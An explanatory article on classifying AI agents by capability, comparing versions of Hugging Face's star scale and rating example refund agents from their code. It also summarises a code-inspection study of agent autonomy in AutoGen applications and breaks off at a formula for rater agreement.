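# Classifying AI agents by technical capability: star ratings and other ladders

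## What a capability rating of an AI agent is for

An AI agent is a software system in which a machine-learned model chooses actions and ordinary program code carries them out in an environment such as a web browser, a company database or a calendar. A capability rating places the system on a ladder by what it can technically do. The best-known ladder is the star scale in *What are agents?*, a documentation page from Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models and publishes software for building agents. The more the model's output determines what the program does next, the more stars the system gets. Other ladders rank systems by how well they do tasks, usually compared with people.

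Ratings are useful because people apply the word "agent" to very different products. Sean Falconer, writing in VentureBeat, gives two examples. One is a chatbot asked to summarise new mail. The other is an AI tool asked why a competitor grew so fast last quarter. It goes through financial reports, news and social media, compares what it finds with internal sales figures, drafts three possible explanations and books a meeting with the team. If the chatbot fails, its user reads a bad summary, whereas a failure of the research tool can lead a whole team to discuss wrong numbers.

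Developers define agents differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and compares it with Anthropic's, under which the language model must direct its own process and use of tools. A mail summariser that runs unprompted every morning fails Anthropic's definition but arguably meets OpenAI's. The paper also reports confusion among users, citing a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants hesitated to type a request at all because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it.

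### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, having learned from a very large body of writing which words tend to follow which. According to Hugging Face's course on agents, large language models are the kind of model most often used in agents. A language model can only produce text, so when it produces a request to send a message or look up a price, another program has to carry it out.

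That other program is the orchestration code, the ordinary software around the model that feeds it input, reads its output and carries out its choices. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) splits this code into a "harness" and a "scaffold". A tool is a function that the model can call through this code, such as a web search, a database query or a payment. "Choose" and "decide" are shorthand here. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 products on the market, uses such words for computational processes and does not attribute human-like intentions to the software.

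Suppose the orchestration code in the competitor example offers the model a report search, a query to the sales database and a calendar function. A run might then go like this:

1. The code passes the model the user's question and a description of the tools.
2. The model's output names the report search and the competitor. A parser, which is a small routine that picks the tool's name and inputs out of the text, reads this. The code runs the search and adds the result to a running record called the memory.
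3. The code calls the model again with the longer record. This time the output names the sales query, and the code fetches the figures and adds them.
4. The next output contains a draft of the explanations and a call to the calendar function. The code creates the meeting, which is the first thing in the run to change anything outside the program.
5. The model's next output marks the task as finished, and the code stops.

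The model produced only text at every step, but that text determined which tool ran, with what inputs, in what order, and when the process ended. Programmers call the order in which a program's steps run, including its branches and loops, the control flow. In the mail summariser, a programmer fixed all of the control flow in advance: fetch the mail, pass it to the model, display the result. The summariser is not an agent under the definition at the start of this section, because its model chooses no action.

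What counts as an agent is partly a matter of taste. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which the programmer sets the steps in advance, from agents, in which the model chooses them. Hugging Face treats agency as a continuous spectrum and counts even a program whose model picks between two branches as having a little. The classic textbook definition, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, is far broader than either and includes a thermostat, because it perceives a temperature and acts on it. The ladders discussed here are for systems built around language models.

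### Performance, control, reach and autonomy

Much of the trouble with ratings comes from running four properties together.

Performance is how well a system does tasks. Evaluators usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. OSWorld, for example, has 369 tasks in common desktop and web applications. The score depends on both the model and the orchestration code around it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says that good orchestration code is necessary but not sufficient for a competent agent, since much of the competence has to come from the model. Performance also varies across domains, so a system rarely has a single level of performance.

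Control is what the orchestration code lets the model decide, and a developer can change it without changing the model. If the developer removed the loop from the competitor example and had the code call the same tools in a fixed order, the model would decide much less but would be just as good at reading a balance sheet.

Reach is what the agent's tools and permissions allow it to change, and whether anyone can undo the change. If the developer swaps the calendar function for one that sends payments, the control flow can stay exactly the same, but the agent's mistakes may now be payments that no one can recover rather than meetings that take a minute to cancel.

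Autonomy is the extent to which a developer has designed the agent to run without its user's involvement. It is lower when the code waits for approval at some steps. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* instead uses the word for the degree to which an agent can decide on and execute actions independently. This sounds closer to control, although the same text also describes approval checkpoints as governing autonomy. Falconer's article labels the Hugging Face stars as levels of "autonomy", but Hugging Face's own table uses "agency".

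In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) give two examples which show that an agent can have a lot of autonomy with little reach, or the reverse. The first agent can use only a calculator, but it runs continuously in the background of an application and works through large volumes of sums unsupervised, so it has little reach and a lot of autonomy. The second has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback, so it has more reach and less autonomy. Neither is simply "more of an agent" than the other. The calculator agent could fill a ledger with wrong totals for a week before anyone checked. The many-tool agent could do more harm in a single step, but its user has a better chance of catching that step beforehand.

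Feng, McDonald and Zhang say the calculator agent lacks "agency". They mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which a short list of tools restricts. Hugging Face uses "agency" to mean the model's influence on the program's workflow, or control. Two readers could therefore agree that an agent has "high agency" but mean different things.

A catalogue of real products has to separate these properties to decide what to include. Staufer and colleagues started from 95 candidates and applied separate tests for autonomy, the complexity of the goals a system can pursue, its interaction with its environment, and its generality. A product had to pass all four before they considered its importance and availability. The goal test required at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, and the environment test required write access to a computer, meaning permission to change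 things as well as read them. The goal test mixes performance with control, so the tests match the four properties above only loosely, but neither scheme uses one property as a proxy for another.

Their ratings also show that a product is often too broad to rate as a whole, so a rating has to specify which configuration it applies to. HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses build their own agents, rates low on autonomy while a customer is designing an agent, but it gets the highest rating once a change in the data alone can trigger the finished agent.

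### Three questions behind the frameworks

Falconer sorts the existing frameworks by the question each one answers. The first group, "What can it do?", classifies agents by their technical construction and abilities, and his main example is the Hugging Face stars. He likes that these frameworks are concrete and map directly onto code, but thinks they are difficult for non-developers who want to know an agent's effect on the world. The second group, "How do we work together?", classifies agents by the user's role. His example is the scale by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, which runs from a user who operates the agent to one who only observes it. Such a scale is directly relevant to oversight, but a crude agent and a sophisticated one can be placed on the same level if both wait for the same approval. The third group, "Who is responsible?", contains frameworks that try to settle whether the user,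 the developer or the platform owner is responsible when an agent does harm. Falconer considers these essential for deployment but not much use as a technical guide.

Falconer works for Confluent, a software vendor, and his article is a practitioner's survey without a stated method for finding and sorting frameworks. His categories are a convenience, and he says they often overlap. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy levels, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce, fit two of them. At the second level, the system can do a range of tasks automatically, which answers "what can it do?", and its principal (the person it works for) must stay ready to take over, which answers "how do we work together?"

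A reader who asks what an agent can do may want to know what the code lets the model decide, or how good the results are. A control-flow ladder such as the star scale measures the first, and a performance ladder measures the second. An agent that loops freely but fails most of its tasks would rank high on the control-flow ladder and low on the performance ladder.

### What an ordinal scale permits

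Stars and levels look like numbers, but they only rank agents, so doing arithmetic with them can mislead. The psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, called a scale ordinal if it only puts things in order, and gave the hardness of minerals as the classic case. A higher value on such a scale means more of the property, but not any particular amount more. The step from zero stars to one therefore need not match the step from two to three, and three stars do not mean three times the control of one star.

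Stevens judged a statistic by whether it still holds when the levels are relabelled. On an ordinal scale, any set of numbers that keeps the order is as good as any other, so a conclusion that changes with the labels reflects the choice of numbers rather than the agents. Suppose one company's agents rate 0, 1 and 3, and another's all rate 1. The first company has the higher average, about 1.3 against 1. If the levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 are relabelled 0, 5, 6 and 7, the order is unchanged, but the averages become 4 and 5 and the second company is ahead. The two companies have the same median, or middle value, under either labelling. Stevens therefore allowed medians and percentiles on ordinal scales and held that averages are in error to the extent that the steps between levels are unequal.

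The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) dispute this in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. They argue that the proper analysis depends on the question being asked, and that statistics forbidden by Stevens's rules have often given useful results. They retell Frederic Lord's parable of a professor who sells football jersey numbers and is accused of giving freshmen unusually low ones. The numbers are only names, yet averaging them is a sensible way to check the accusation. Stevens himself had conceded part of the point, granting that averaging ordinal data often works in practice.

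Averaging star ratings can be justified, but only if there is a reason to treat the steps between levels as equal for the purpose at hand. Hugging Face's table gives no such reason, because its levels describe kinds of code, not quantities. Adding a star rating to an autonomy level to get an overall score is even harder to justify, because it requires deciding how much of one property equals a given amount of the other.

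### The decisions that call for a rating

A developer's main decision is how much control to give the model, and the usual advice is to give it little. Hugging Face uses the example of a website for surfing trips. If every customer wants either information or a salesperson, the developer can write a search bar and a contact form and needs no agent. Hugging Face calls the result "100% reliable". That overstates the reliability of ordinary software, but a fixed path does remove the model as a source of error. Neither path works for a customer who has forgotten a passport, may arrive two days late, and wants to know about surfing on Tuesday with cancellation insurance. To handle such a request, the developer may want a loop in which the model can check the weather, travel distances and staff availability.

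Each higher level requires the developer to build more. A model that calls tools needs a parser, and one that runs a loop also needs a memory. Anthropic adds that agents cost more and that their errors can compound from one step to the next. It recommends extensive testing in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside it, and also mentions stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of rounds. A developer who rates the design before writing the code knows which of these the project will need and can consider whether a lower level would do.

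An evaluator has to decide what to test in a system that someone else built, and what to compare the system with. A program that calls one tool needs different tests from one that pursues a goal over many steps, but Lassiter and Bent point out that researchers may report on both under the same name. For the program that calls one tool, it may be enough to check whether it picks the right function with the right inputs, while a program that works over many steps also has to be tested for whether it recovers from a failed step, repeats steps without making progress, and stops.

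An evaluator can also use a rating to see that results for the underlying model are not enough. Using information up to the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety documentation for only four of the 30 products they studied. Most of the evaluations that developers had published were of the underlying model. An evaluator who knows that the code runs the model in a loop and gives it write access has reason to ask for tests of the whole system, and to consider whether to run them in a sandbox first.

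## The star scale and its three versions

The star scale has three versions, which give some very common agents different ratings. The first appeared in December 2024 in *Introducing smolagents, a simple library to build agents*, a Hugging Face blog post by Roucher, Noyan and Wolf that launched smolagents, a collection of ready-made code for building agents. Hugging Face later put a different version into the library's documentation. The third version is in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell, Ghosh and two other Hugging Face researchers. It adapts the launch post's table, adding a fourth star and a column on who is in control. The paper first appeared in February 2025, and its October 2025 revision still has the four-star table.

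From here on, star ratings are out of four and follow Mitchell and colleagues, except where the text names another version.

### What passes to the model at each level

Each level comes with a line of example code, in which "llm" stands for large language model. Suppose an online shop wants a program to handle customer mail.

At zero stars, the line of code is `print_llm_output(llm_response)`. The program sends a complaint to the model and prints the summary it returns. Like the mail summariser, it takes the same next step whatever the summary contains. Mitchell and colleagues call this a simple processor. It is hardly an agent even by their own definition, which requires a system to be able to create plans that suit the context.

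A one-star program is a router: `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()`. The shop's program uses the model to decide whether the customer wants a refund, then opens either the refund form or the help pages. The programmer wrote both paths, and the model's output only selects one. The model can select the wrong path, but the programmer has only two to test.

A tool call, `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)`, gets two stars. The model now chooses a function, such as one that issues refunds, and supplies its arguments ("args"), the inputs it needs, such as an order number and an amount. This is a bigger step up from the router than it looks in the code, because a refund function can do something different for every order and amount. The programmer can no longer test every outcome, although she can still write a limit into the function itself. After the call, the program ends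 or continues to whatever step the programmer put next.

At three stars the program becomes a multi-step agent: `while should_continue(): execute_next_step()`. A `while` loop repeats an instruction for as long as some condition holds, and here the model's output determines whether it does. The shop's agent might look up the order, find that the parcel left the warehouse, check the courier's record, issue a refund and stop. Each step can depend on the result of the one before, and another complaint might take more or fewer steps, so the programmer no longer knows in advance how long a run will be. She can usually still limit it, though. In smolagents, Hugging Face caps the loop at 20 steps unless the developer changes the maximum.

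The line for four stars is `create_code(user_request); execute()`. The model writes a program and the orchestration code runs it. If the shop's manager asks which customers have waited more than two weeks for a refund, and nobody has built a tool for that, a three-star agent may have to look up orders one at a time. A four-star agent can write a short script that compares dates across the whole order file. An assistant that suggests a script for the manager to copy is still a simple processor, because the rating requires the system to run the code. The agent's job doesn't have to be programming. The project page for Hugging Face's *smolagents* library distinguishes a code agent, which writes its own actions in code, from an agent that people use to write code.

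### The column on control

Mitchell and colleagues also list, for each level, what remains with the human and what the system controls.

| Stars | Name | Human controls | System controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Simple processor | Everything | Nothing |
| 1 | Router | How functions are done | When |
| 2 | Tool call | What functions are done | How |
| 3 | Multi-step agent | What functions exist | Which to do, when and how |
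| 4 | Fully autonomous agent | Nothing | Everything |

The description in the row for tool calls does not match its example code. The description has the human controlling what functions are done, which implies that the programmer has already picked the function and left only the arguments to the model. But the code contains `llm_chosen_tool`, so the model picks the function as well. For example, it could choose between a refund, a replacement and a discount code, rather than only fill in the amount of a refund that the program always issues. Where the description and the code disagree, the code is the better guide, because a rater can look for the same pattern in a real program.

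The word "human" is also vague about who is meant. *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?*, a Hugging Face blog post from January 2025 with an earlier form of the four-star table, uses "the developer" throughout the column. This is more accurate, because a customer who writes to the shop can't choose which functions exist, whether the program that answers has one star or three.

Mitchell and colleagues write that higher levels correspond to less input from the user and less code from the developer. Neither claim follows from the example lines. A `while` loop can include a step that waits for the user's approval. The developer writes fewer fixed paths at the higher levels but has to add the parser and the memory, unless a library such as smolagents supplies them.

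### The same agent in three tables

Miroslaw Staron, a professor of software engineering, reproduces the launch post's table in *Agents, agents, better agents…*. The same rankings appear in Hugging Face's *What is an Agent?*, a unit of its course, with a credit to the conceptual guide for smolagents. That guide presumably once carried the launch version. Hugging Face's site now has two conflicting three-star tables, as well as the four-star one on its blog.

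| Kind of program | Launch post | Later documentation | Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| Router | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| Tool call | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| Multi-step agent | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| Multi-agent system | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Not a level |
| Code agent | Not listed | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |

All three tables agree on everything up to the tool call. They differ on where to place the multi-step agent, which is probably what most people have in mind when they talk about agents. It is at the top level in the launch post, shares the middle level with a single tool call in the documentation, and is one level below the top in Mitchell and colleagues' table. Staron remarks that he has "done level one and two, maybe parts of level three". He was reading the launch table, where the multi-step agent is level three. Someone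 who checked his remark against the current documentation would conclude that he had been experimenting with multi-agent systems or code agents.

Hugging Face does not explain why the multi-step agent lost a star. One possible reason appears in the longer code sample below the documentation's table, where the line in the loop that gets the next action from the model has the comment "this is the tool-calling part". If a multi-step agent is just a repeated tool call, giving both the same rating makes some sense. But the repetition makes the length of a run unpredictable, and a rating of two stars out of three no longer shows whether a program repeats its tool calls.

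In a multi-agent system, one agent can start another. The example code is `if llm_trigger(): execute_agent()`, which is a router with an agent at the end of one branch. Suppose the shop's program only decides whether to pass a complaint to a second agent that handles refunds. The first model has no more control than the model in any other router, yet the combination gets the highest rating in both three-star tables. The rating must come either from what the second agent does or from the number of agents, which is a different property.

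Mitchell and colleagues note in the caption to their table that developers can combine systems to build multi-agent systems. They list the number of agents separately, among features such as how many kinds of task an agent can do. This seems right, since combining two routers does not produce a loop. But the caption has no rule for rating a combination whose parts are on different levels.

The launch table omits code agents, even though smolagents was largely a library for building them. Most likely, Roucher, Noyan and Wolf regarded code as a format for expressing actions. At each step of a loop, the model commonly expresses its chosen action in JSON, a structured text format, by giving the name of a tool and its arguments. A code agent writes a few lines of Python code instead. On this reading, it is a multi-step agent that uses a better format for its actions.

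Having the model write its actions in code instead of JSON seems to change more than the format. Hugging Face argues for code in its documentation because it lets the model nest actions, define sets of actions to reuse, and store an action's result, such as a generated image, for later. To find the warmest of 20 towns using JSON, the model typically requests the weather in one or several towns, and the orchestration code makes the calls and returns the results for the model to compare. With Python, the model can write a single step that loops over all 20 towns, compares the temperatures and returns only the warmest. The model then also writes the branches and loops inside that step. In the documentation's table, code agents define their own tools and start other agents.

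A developer who switches a multi-step agent from JSON to code keeps the same rating on the launch table but gains a star on either of the later ones. The four-star version is the most useful of the three because it ranks one tool call, a loop of tool calls and running new code separately, and keeps the number of agents out of the rating.

### Whether each level contains the one below

A ladder is easiest to interpret if its levels are nested, so that the model controls everything it controlled on the levels below, plus something new. If the star scale were nested, the model in a three-star program would control a loop, choose tools and choose branches. The scale is not nested if its example code and descriptions are taken literally, although it looks that way.

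The step from router to tool call is fairly sound, since choosing between two functions that need no arguments is the same as choosing a branch. The control column in Hugging Face's January table doesn't fit this, however. According to that column, a model acting as a router controls when functions are done, but at two stars, the tool-call level, the model controls how they are done and the developer controls when.

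The step to three stars is less sound. The shop's program could have the model draft a reply to a customer, ask it whether the draft is good enough, and repeat until the answer is yes. The model would then control iteration and continuation, which is all the description of three stars requires. But it would never choose a function or its arguments, because the loop only redrafts. The one-line example in the documentation doesn't exclude such a program, though the longer sample would, because its loop has tool calling built in.

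Nesting fails most clearly at the top, because the four-star example has no loop: it creates code, executes it and ends. A spreadsheet assistant that turns "average sales by month" into a ten-line script, runs it once and shows the answer therefore gets four stars. That is one more than the agent that spends 15 minutes going back and forth between the order database and the courier's website, deciding what to do next after every result.

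One defence of this ranking is that a model writing code can express everything the lower levels allow. A script can contain branches, function calls and loops, so a model that writes one decides on all of those at once, and need not choose them from a list that a programmer drew up.

In the one-shot program, the model has to write the whole script before it sees any results. It can allow for predictable problems, such as an empty cell, but if the dates are in a format that the script cannot read, the script crashes and the run ends. A multi-step agent would get the error message back and could try something else. Each program therefore gives the model a kind of control that the other does not.

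Ranking the code generator higher is then a judgement that writing new code matters more than being able to continue. Mitchell and colleagues justify this judgement in their discussion of security. They argue that at every level up to three stars, developers control the code that an agent can access and can, for instance, block it from communicating with third parties. An agent that creates and runs new code can cause breaches that its developers did not foresee. This is a reasonable basis for an order, but it means that the scale shifts slightly between three stars and four, from how much of the control flow the model decides to what a developer can anticipate.

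How much this matters in practice depends on how many four-star programs run only once. The code agents in smolagents run in a loop. In *The smolagents version*, Imankulov (2026) describes a news reader he built this way, with an empty list of tools. At each step the model writes a snippet of Python, the library runs it, and whatever the snippet prints or returns goes back to the model as the next observation. The run ends when the model's code calls `final_answer`. Because this agent both writes code and loops, ranking it above a multi-step agent that can only pick from listed tools is uncontroversial. The anomaly is confined to one-shot generators, but these are easy to build and not unusual, so a four-star rating should come with a note on whether the program loops.

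### Two definitions of "fully autonomous"

Mitchell and colleagues call a four-star program a fully autonomous agent, and they recommend in their paper's title that nobody develop one. Applying that recommendation requires knowing what the top level includes, but the paper defines the top level in two ways. This problem is separate from their argument that risk rises with the level.

In the table, an agent is fully autonomous if the model "creates & executes new code". In the introduction, fully autonomous agents are systems that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". The January blog post has a variant of the introduction's definition, in which the code goes "beyond constrained code options controlled by the developer".

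The spreadsheet assistant falls into different classes under the table and the introduction's definition. Suppose its scripts run in a sandbox with no internet connection, no access to any file but the spreadsheet, and a ten-second time limit. By the table, it is fully autonomous and should not exist, because it creates and executes new code. By the introduction's definition, it is probably semi-autonomous, because its code stays within limits that the developer set beforehand. Mitchell and colleagues think semi-autonomous agents have a better balance of benefits and risks. Their employer's own library, smolagents, is designed to build code agents, which are all fully autonomous by the table. By the introduction's definition, those that run under adequate constraints would be semi-autonomous, and smolagents supports running them in a sandbox.

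The narrower definition is surely closer to what the paper argues against. The paper later warns about "complete freedom for code creation and execution", which a locked-down spreadsheet script doesn't have. Its table is inconsistent with this because it leaves the human no control at four stars. The January version was worded more carefully, since the developer still defined the agent's high-level functions even at that level.

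The narrower definition is hard to apply, though. Nearly every program runs under some constraint, if only the permissions of its user account, so on a strict reading almost nothing would qualify. "Beyond" might instead mean that the agent can get past its constraints. But then the rating would depend on the sandbox, and a developer couldn't determine it from the agent's code. Two identical agents would get different ratings if one ran in a sandbox with a security hole.

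The name is also a problem because the spreadsheet assistant has little autonomy in the sense used so far. It acts only when its user types a request, and then it stops. Calling it fully autonomous would be misleading even if it had no sandbox.

The table's definition is the workable one for rating agents. It gives an agent four stars if its model writes new code and the program runs it, whatever the constraints. Those constraints still need recording, but separately from the stars. The term "fully autonomous" is best kept for discussing Mitchell and colleagues' position, which is more fairly read with the narrower definition.

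## Rating an agent from its code

Hugging Face's tables give one line of example code for each level. A real program can have thousands of lines and match several of the examples, so a rater needs a procedure for choosing a single rating. The procedure here requires reading the code but not running the agent.

### The procedure

1. Fix the unit. Write down what the rating applies to: the model, the orchestration code, the tools, the settings, and the version of each.
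2. Start at every call to the model, follow the output through the program, and mark each place where it affects what the program does next.
3. Classify each place. Selecting a branch gets one star, selecting a function or its arguments gets two, deciding whether a loop continues gets three, and supplying code that the program runs gets four.
4. Take the highest of these. If there are no marked places, the rating is zero.
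5. Record the evidence: the file, the line and any setting that decided the rating.
6. State which changes would require a new rating.

The smolagents library can produce much of the record for step 1 for an agent built with it. According to Hugging Face's *Agents*, the reference page for version 1.26.0, the `save` function writes out the code of each tool, any agents that the main agent manages, the prompts, and a file describing the agent. The rater should add version numbers, because the page warns that the library is experimental and may change at any time. Some settings already have new names. An older copy of Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* uses `use_e2b_executor=True` to have an outside company, E2B, run the agent's code in a sandbox. In version 1.26.0 the setting is `executor_type`, so a rater who searched for the old name could wrongly conclude that the code runs on the developer's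 own machine.

In step 2, the developer's own files may show very little. A smolagents program can be a few lines that create an agent and call `agent.run(task)`, because the loop is inside the library. Both of the library's agent types are built on the `MultiStepAgent` class, so a `ToolCallingAgent`, which requests tools in JSON, normally gets three stars, and a `CodeAgent`, which writes Python, gets four.

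Not every loop around a model call counts. A program that summarises 50 messages one after another has a loop, but the number of messages determines its length, so the program gets zero stars. Retries are less clear. If a program asks the model for a date and repeats the request until the reply is in the right format, the model's output affects how often the loop runs. But the programmer wrote the test, and a reply that passes it only lets the program continue to the next predetermined step. It makes sense to ignore such loops, because otherwise a summariser with a length check would get as many stars as an agent that investigates a complaint.

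Taking the highest rating in step 4 is safe on an ordinal scale, but it lets one rarely used function determine the rating of a whole product, so it is worth recording which line was responsible. A place in the code that the settings switch off doesn't count, but the record should mention the setting.

A new tool, a changed setting, an added agent or a library upgrade can change the rating. A new model needs a new record but normally gets the same stars, since the code lets it decide the same things. Changes to external tools are the easiest to miss. Many agents load these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to other software. In an example from Hugging Face, an agent gets its tools from a package for searching medical papers, and the code specifies version 0.1.3. If the developer left out the version number, a later run could load a newer release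 with an extra tool, and the old rating might be wrong even though nobody had edited the agent.

### The refund agent in five builds

An online shop that wants a program to handle customer complaints can build it in at least five ways. In the pseudocode, `llm` returns the model's output and `parse` picks out a tool's name and arguments.

Build A drafts a reply for a clerk.

```
draft = llm(complaint)
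show_to_clerk(draft)
```

It gets zero stars even if the clerk follows the draft word for word and issues a refund, because a person connects the model's output to the refund.

Build B picks one of two routes.

```
if llm(complaint) == "refund":
    open_refund_form()
else:
    open_help_pages()
```

It gets one star, for the `if`.

Build C makes one tool call, which can issue a refund.

```
tools = [issue_refund, send_replacement]
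call = parse(llm(complaint, tools))
run(call.tool, call.arguments)
```

It gets two stars. It would still get two if `issue_refund` were the only tool and the model supplied only the amount, because the model would still control how the program carries out the refund.

Build D works on the case until it is closed.

```
tools = [look_up_order, check_courier, issue_refund, close_case]
memory = [complaint]
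while case_is_open():
    call = parse(llm(memory, tools))
    result = run(call.tool, call.arguments)
    memory.add(call, result)
```

It gets three stars, although the model doesn't appear in the `while` line. The rater has to trace what ends the loop. The case stays open until `close_case` runs, and `close_case` runs only when the model's output requests it.

Build E writes its own code and runs it in a sandbox that contains a copy of the order file but no payment tool.

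```
memory = [complaint]
finished = False
while not finished:
    script = llm(memory)
    result, finished = sandbox.run(script)
    memory.add(script, result)
show_to_clerk(result)
```

A script that calls a function named `final_answer` sets `finished` to true. Build E gets four stars, with a note that it loops. It might work out what the shop owes a customer whose order arrived in three parcels, one of them damaged, but it cannot pay the customer. Build C can, so it may matter more to the shop.

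| Build | Stars | Line that decides the rating | Change that would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | None | Opening a form according to the draft's wording |
| B | 1 | `if llm(complaint) == "refund"` | Letting the output name the function to run |
| C | 2 | `run(call.tool, call.arguments)` | Repeating the call until the model's output ends the loop |
| D | 3 | `while case_is_open()` | Adding a tool that runs Python |
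| E | 4 | `sandbox.run(script)` | None |

### Hard cases

Build D still gets three stars if its steps are capped. In smolagents, a developer can set the cap, `max_steps`, for the agent or for a single run. If the cap is 20, the model still determines what happens at each step and whether the run ends after two steps or uses all 20. With `max_steps=1`, the loop can never repeat, so build D is just build C with more tools and gets two stars. The library also lets developers supply `final_answer_checks`, functions that test an answer before the program accepts it. The model then can't end the run with an answer that fails these checks, but its output still largely determines how long the run lasts, so the rating stays at three.

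Many code agents run their scripts in a restricted interpreter, a program that executes Python but blocks some operations. smolagents uses one by default. Hugging Face's *Python code executors* explains that it limits which modules a script can import, which built-in functions it can use, and how long it can run, but warns that it "is not a security sandbox". In the older tutorial's example, if a developer permits Pillow, an ordinary image-processing package, a script could save thousands of images and fill the disk.

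An agent with a restricted interpreter still gets four stars, because the model can combine the permitted operations in ways that the programmer never wrote. Hugging Face similarly says that code agents arguably give the model "much higher agency" than other designs. An agent would get three stars if its interpreter accepted only a single call to a listed function at each step, with no variables, branches or loops, because the model would then be making tool calls in Python notation. Moving an agent from the restricted interpreter to a remote sandbox can reduce its reach but doesn't change its star rating.

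A `ToolCallingAgent` would normally get three stars because its model picks from listed tools, but it gets four if one of those tools runs code the model writes. Hugging Face's *Built-in Tools* includes `PythonInterpreterTool`, which executes Python. With this tool, the model can write a script and submit it as the tool's argument. It would be odd to rate the agent below a code agent just because the script arrives inside a JSON request.

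The `add_base_tools` setting alone may be enough to cause this. It is off by default, and turning it on gives the agent a standard set of tools. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Base tools in smolagents*, someone who had read the code said these were "probably" a Python interpreter, a web search and a tool for visiting webpages. A rater should check the list in the code of the installed version.

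Terminal tools also belong at four stars, since a terminal command is code. Database tools are harder to rate. If the programmer wrote the query and the model only fills in an order number, the query is an ordinary tool call. If the model writes the entire query, the database runs code the programmer has never seen, so the consistent rating is four stars, even if the query can only read data. Some raters will think that's too high for an assistant that looks up sales figures. This is probably the most debatable ruling here, so the record should state which rating the rater chose.

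Suppose that build B starts build D instead of opening the refund form. Mitchell and colleagues' table has no rule for such combinations. A workable one is to rate each agent separately, give the whole system the highest rating, and name the agent responsible for it. Build B alone still gets one star, but the combined system gets three because the shop has deployed a loop. The smolagents code gives some support for ignoring the number of agents, since the same function executes calls to tools and to managed agents.

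The rule must also count loops between agents. If two routers can each pass a complaint to the other, the complaint may go back and forth any number of times, so the system has a loop that neither router has alone and gets three stars. If one of the agents belongs to another company and its code is unavailable, the system's rating is only a minimum.

An approval gate is a point where the program waits for a person's consent. In the example in Hugging Face's *Human-in-the-Loop*, the agent produces a plan, then the program pauses so the user can approve the plan, change it or cancel the run. LangChain, which also makes software for building agents, offers a gate on individual actions. According to its *Human-in-the-loop*, the software checks each tool call against a policy that the developer sets and can pause, for example, before the agent writes to a file.

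Gates don't lower the star rating. If a clerk has to approve every refund in build C, the model's output still determines the function and the amount, and one click carries them out, whereas in build A she has to issue the refund herself. A clerk with 200 cases waiting may click without reading. The gate does lower the agent's autonomy, so the record should list it next to the stars. The library's `UserInputTool`, which puts a question to the user, is not a gate, because the model's output determines whether the program calls it.

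### The code-inspection study

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant test of rating agents from their code. The researchers wanted an assessment that was cheap enough to apply to many agents and avoided the risk of running them. They tried it on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building systems in which one or more agents converse and use tools.

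They define autonomy as a system's ability to implement decisions without human oversight. They divide it into impact, or what the system could do, and oversight, or how people monitor and direct it. Two of the attributes in the table, actions and environment, measure impact, and the other three measure oversight. Each attribute has three levels. The last two columns show how many of the ten applications scored at the lower, middle and higher levels, and how well the raters agreed.

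| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Applications | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Arbitrary code | 0, 2, 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing power | Docker container | Internet and local machine | 1, 2, 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Order fixed in advance | Flexible but finite | No set end | 2, 5, 3 | 0.67 |
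| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about stopping | Never consults the user | 2, 1, 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | 5, 5, 0 | 0.47 |

A Docker container is a closed-off environment in which a program can run without directly changing the machine that hosts it.

Three researchers scored each application by looking for particular settings in its source code, and the study reports their consensus. For orchestration, they checked the maximum number of conversation rounds or automatic replies. For the human in the loop, they checked `human_input_mode`, which a developer can set to always, terminate or never. For actions, they mainly checked `code_execution_config`. An application that sets it to `False` gets a lower score, or a middle one if the instructions to the model also tell it to execute functions. An application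 without that `False` gets the highest score, so a rater has to know the framework's defaults.

The researchers chose five of the applications from popular projects that depend on AutoGen, and five others that they considered significant. The ten were AutoGen Studio, Composio, Sibyl System, Dream Team, GraphRag_Ollama, AutoTx, Letta, h2oGPT, Langflow and GPT-Academic. Letta and Langflow got the highest score on everything except observability. GraphRag_Ollama, which reasons over a body of data, was the only one that never scored above the middle. Most developers had kept AutoGen's default settings, but Composio's code repeatedly overrides the default to run the agents' code outside Docker. Cihon and colleagues conclude that whoever sets a framework's defaults has a lot of influence over the products built on it.

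Some of the scores are hard to reconcile with the scoring rules. The study says that in both Dream Team and GraphRag_Ollama, one sub-agent consults a person and the others don't. The rules put such a mixture at the middle level for human in the loop, yet Dream Team got the highest score and GraphRag_Ollama the lowest. The rule for the lowest environment level also doesn't ensure the limits on internet access that the level is meant to represent. It only requires that Docker is on and that the developer hasn't configured a browser, and the study itself notes that code in a Docker container can reach the internet by default.

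### How well the raters agreed

The study measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

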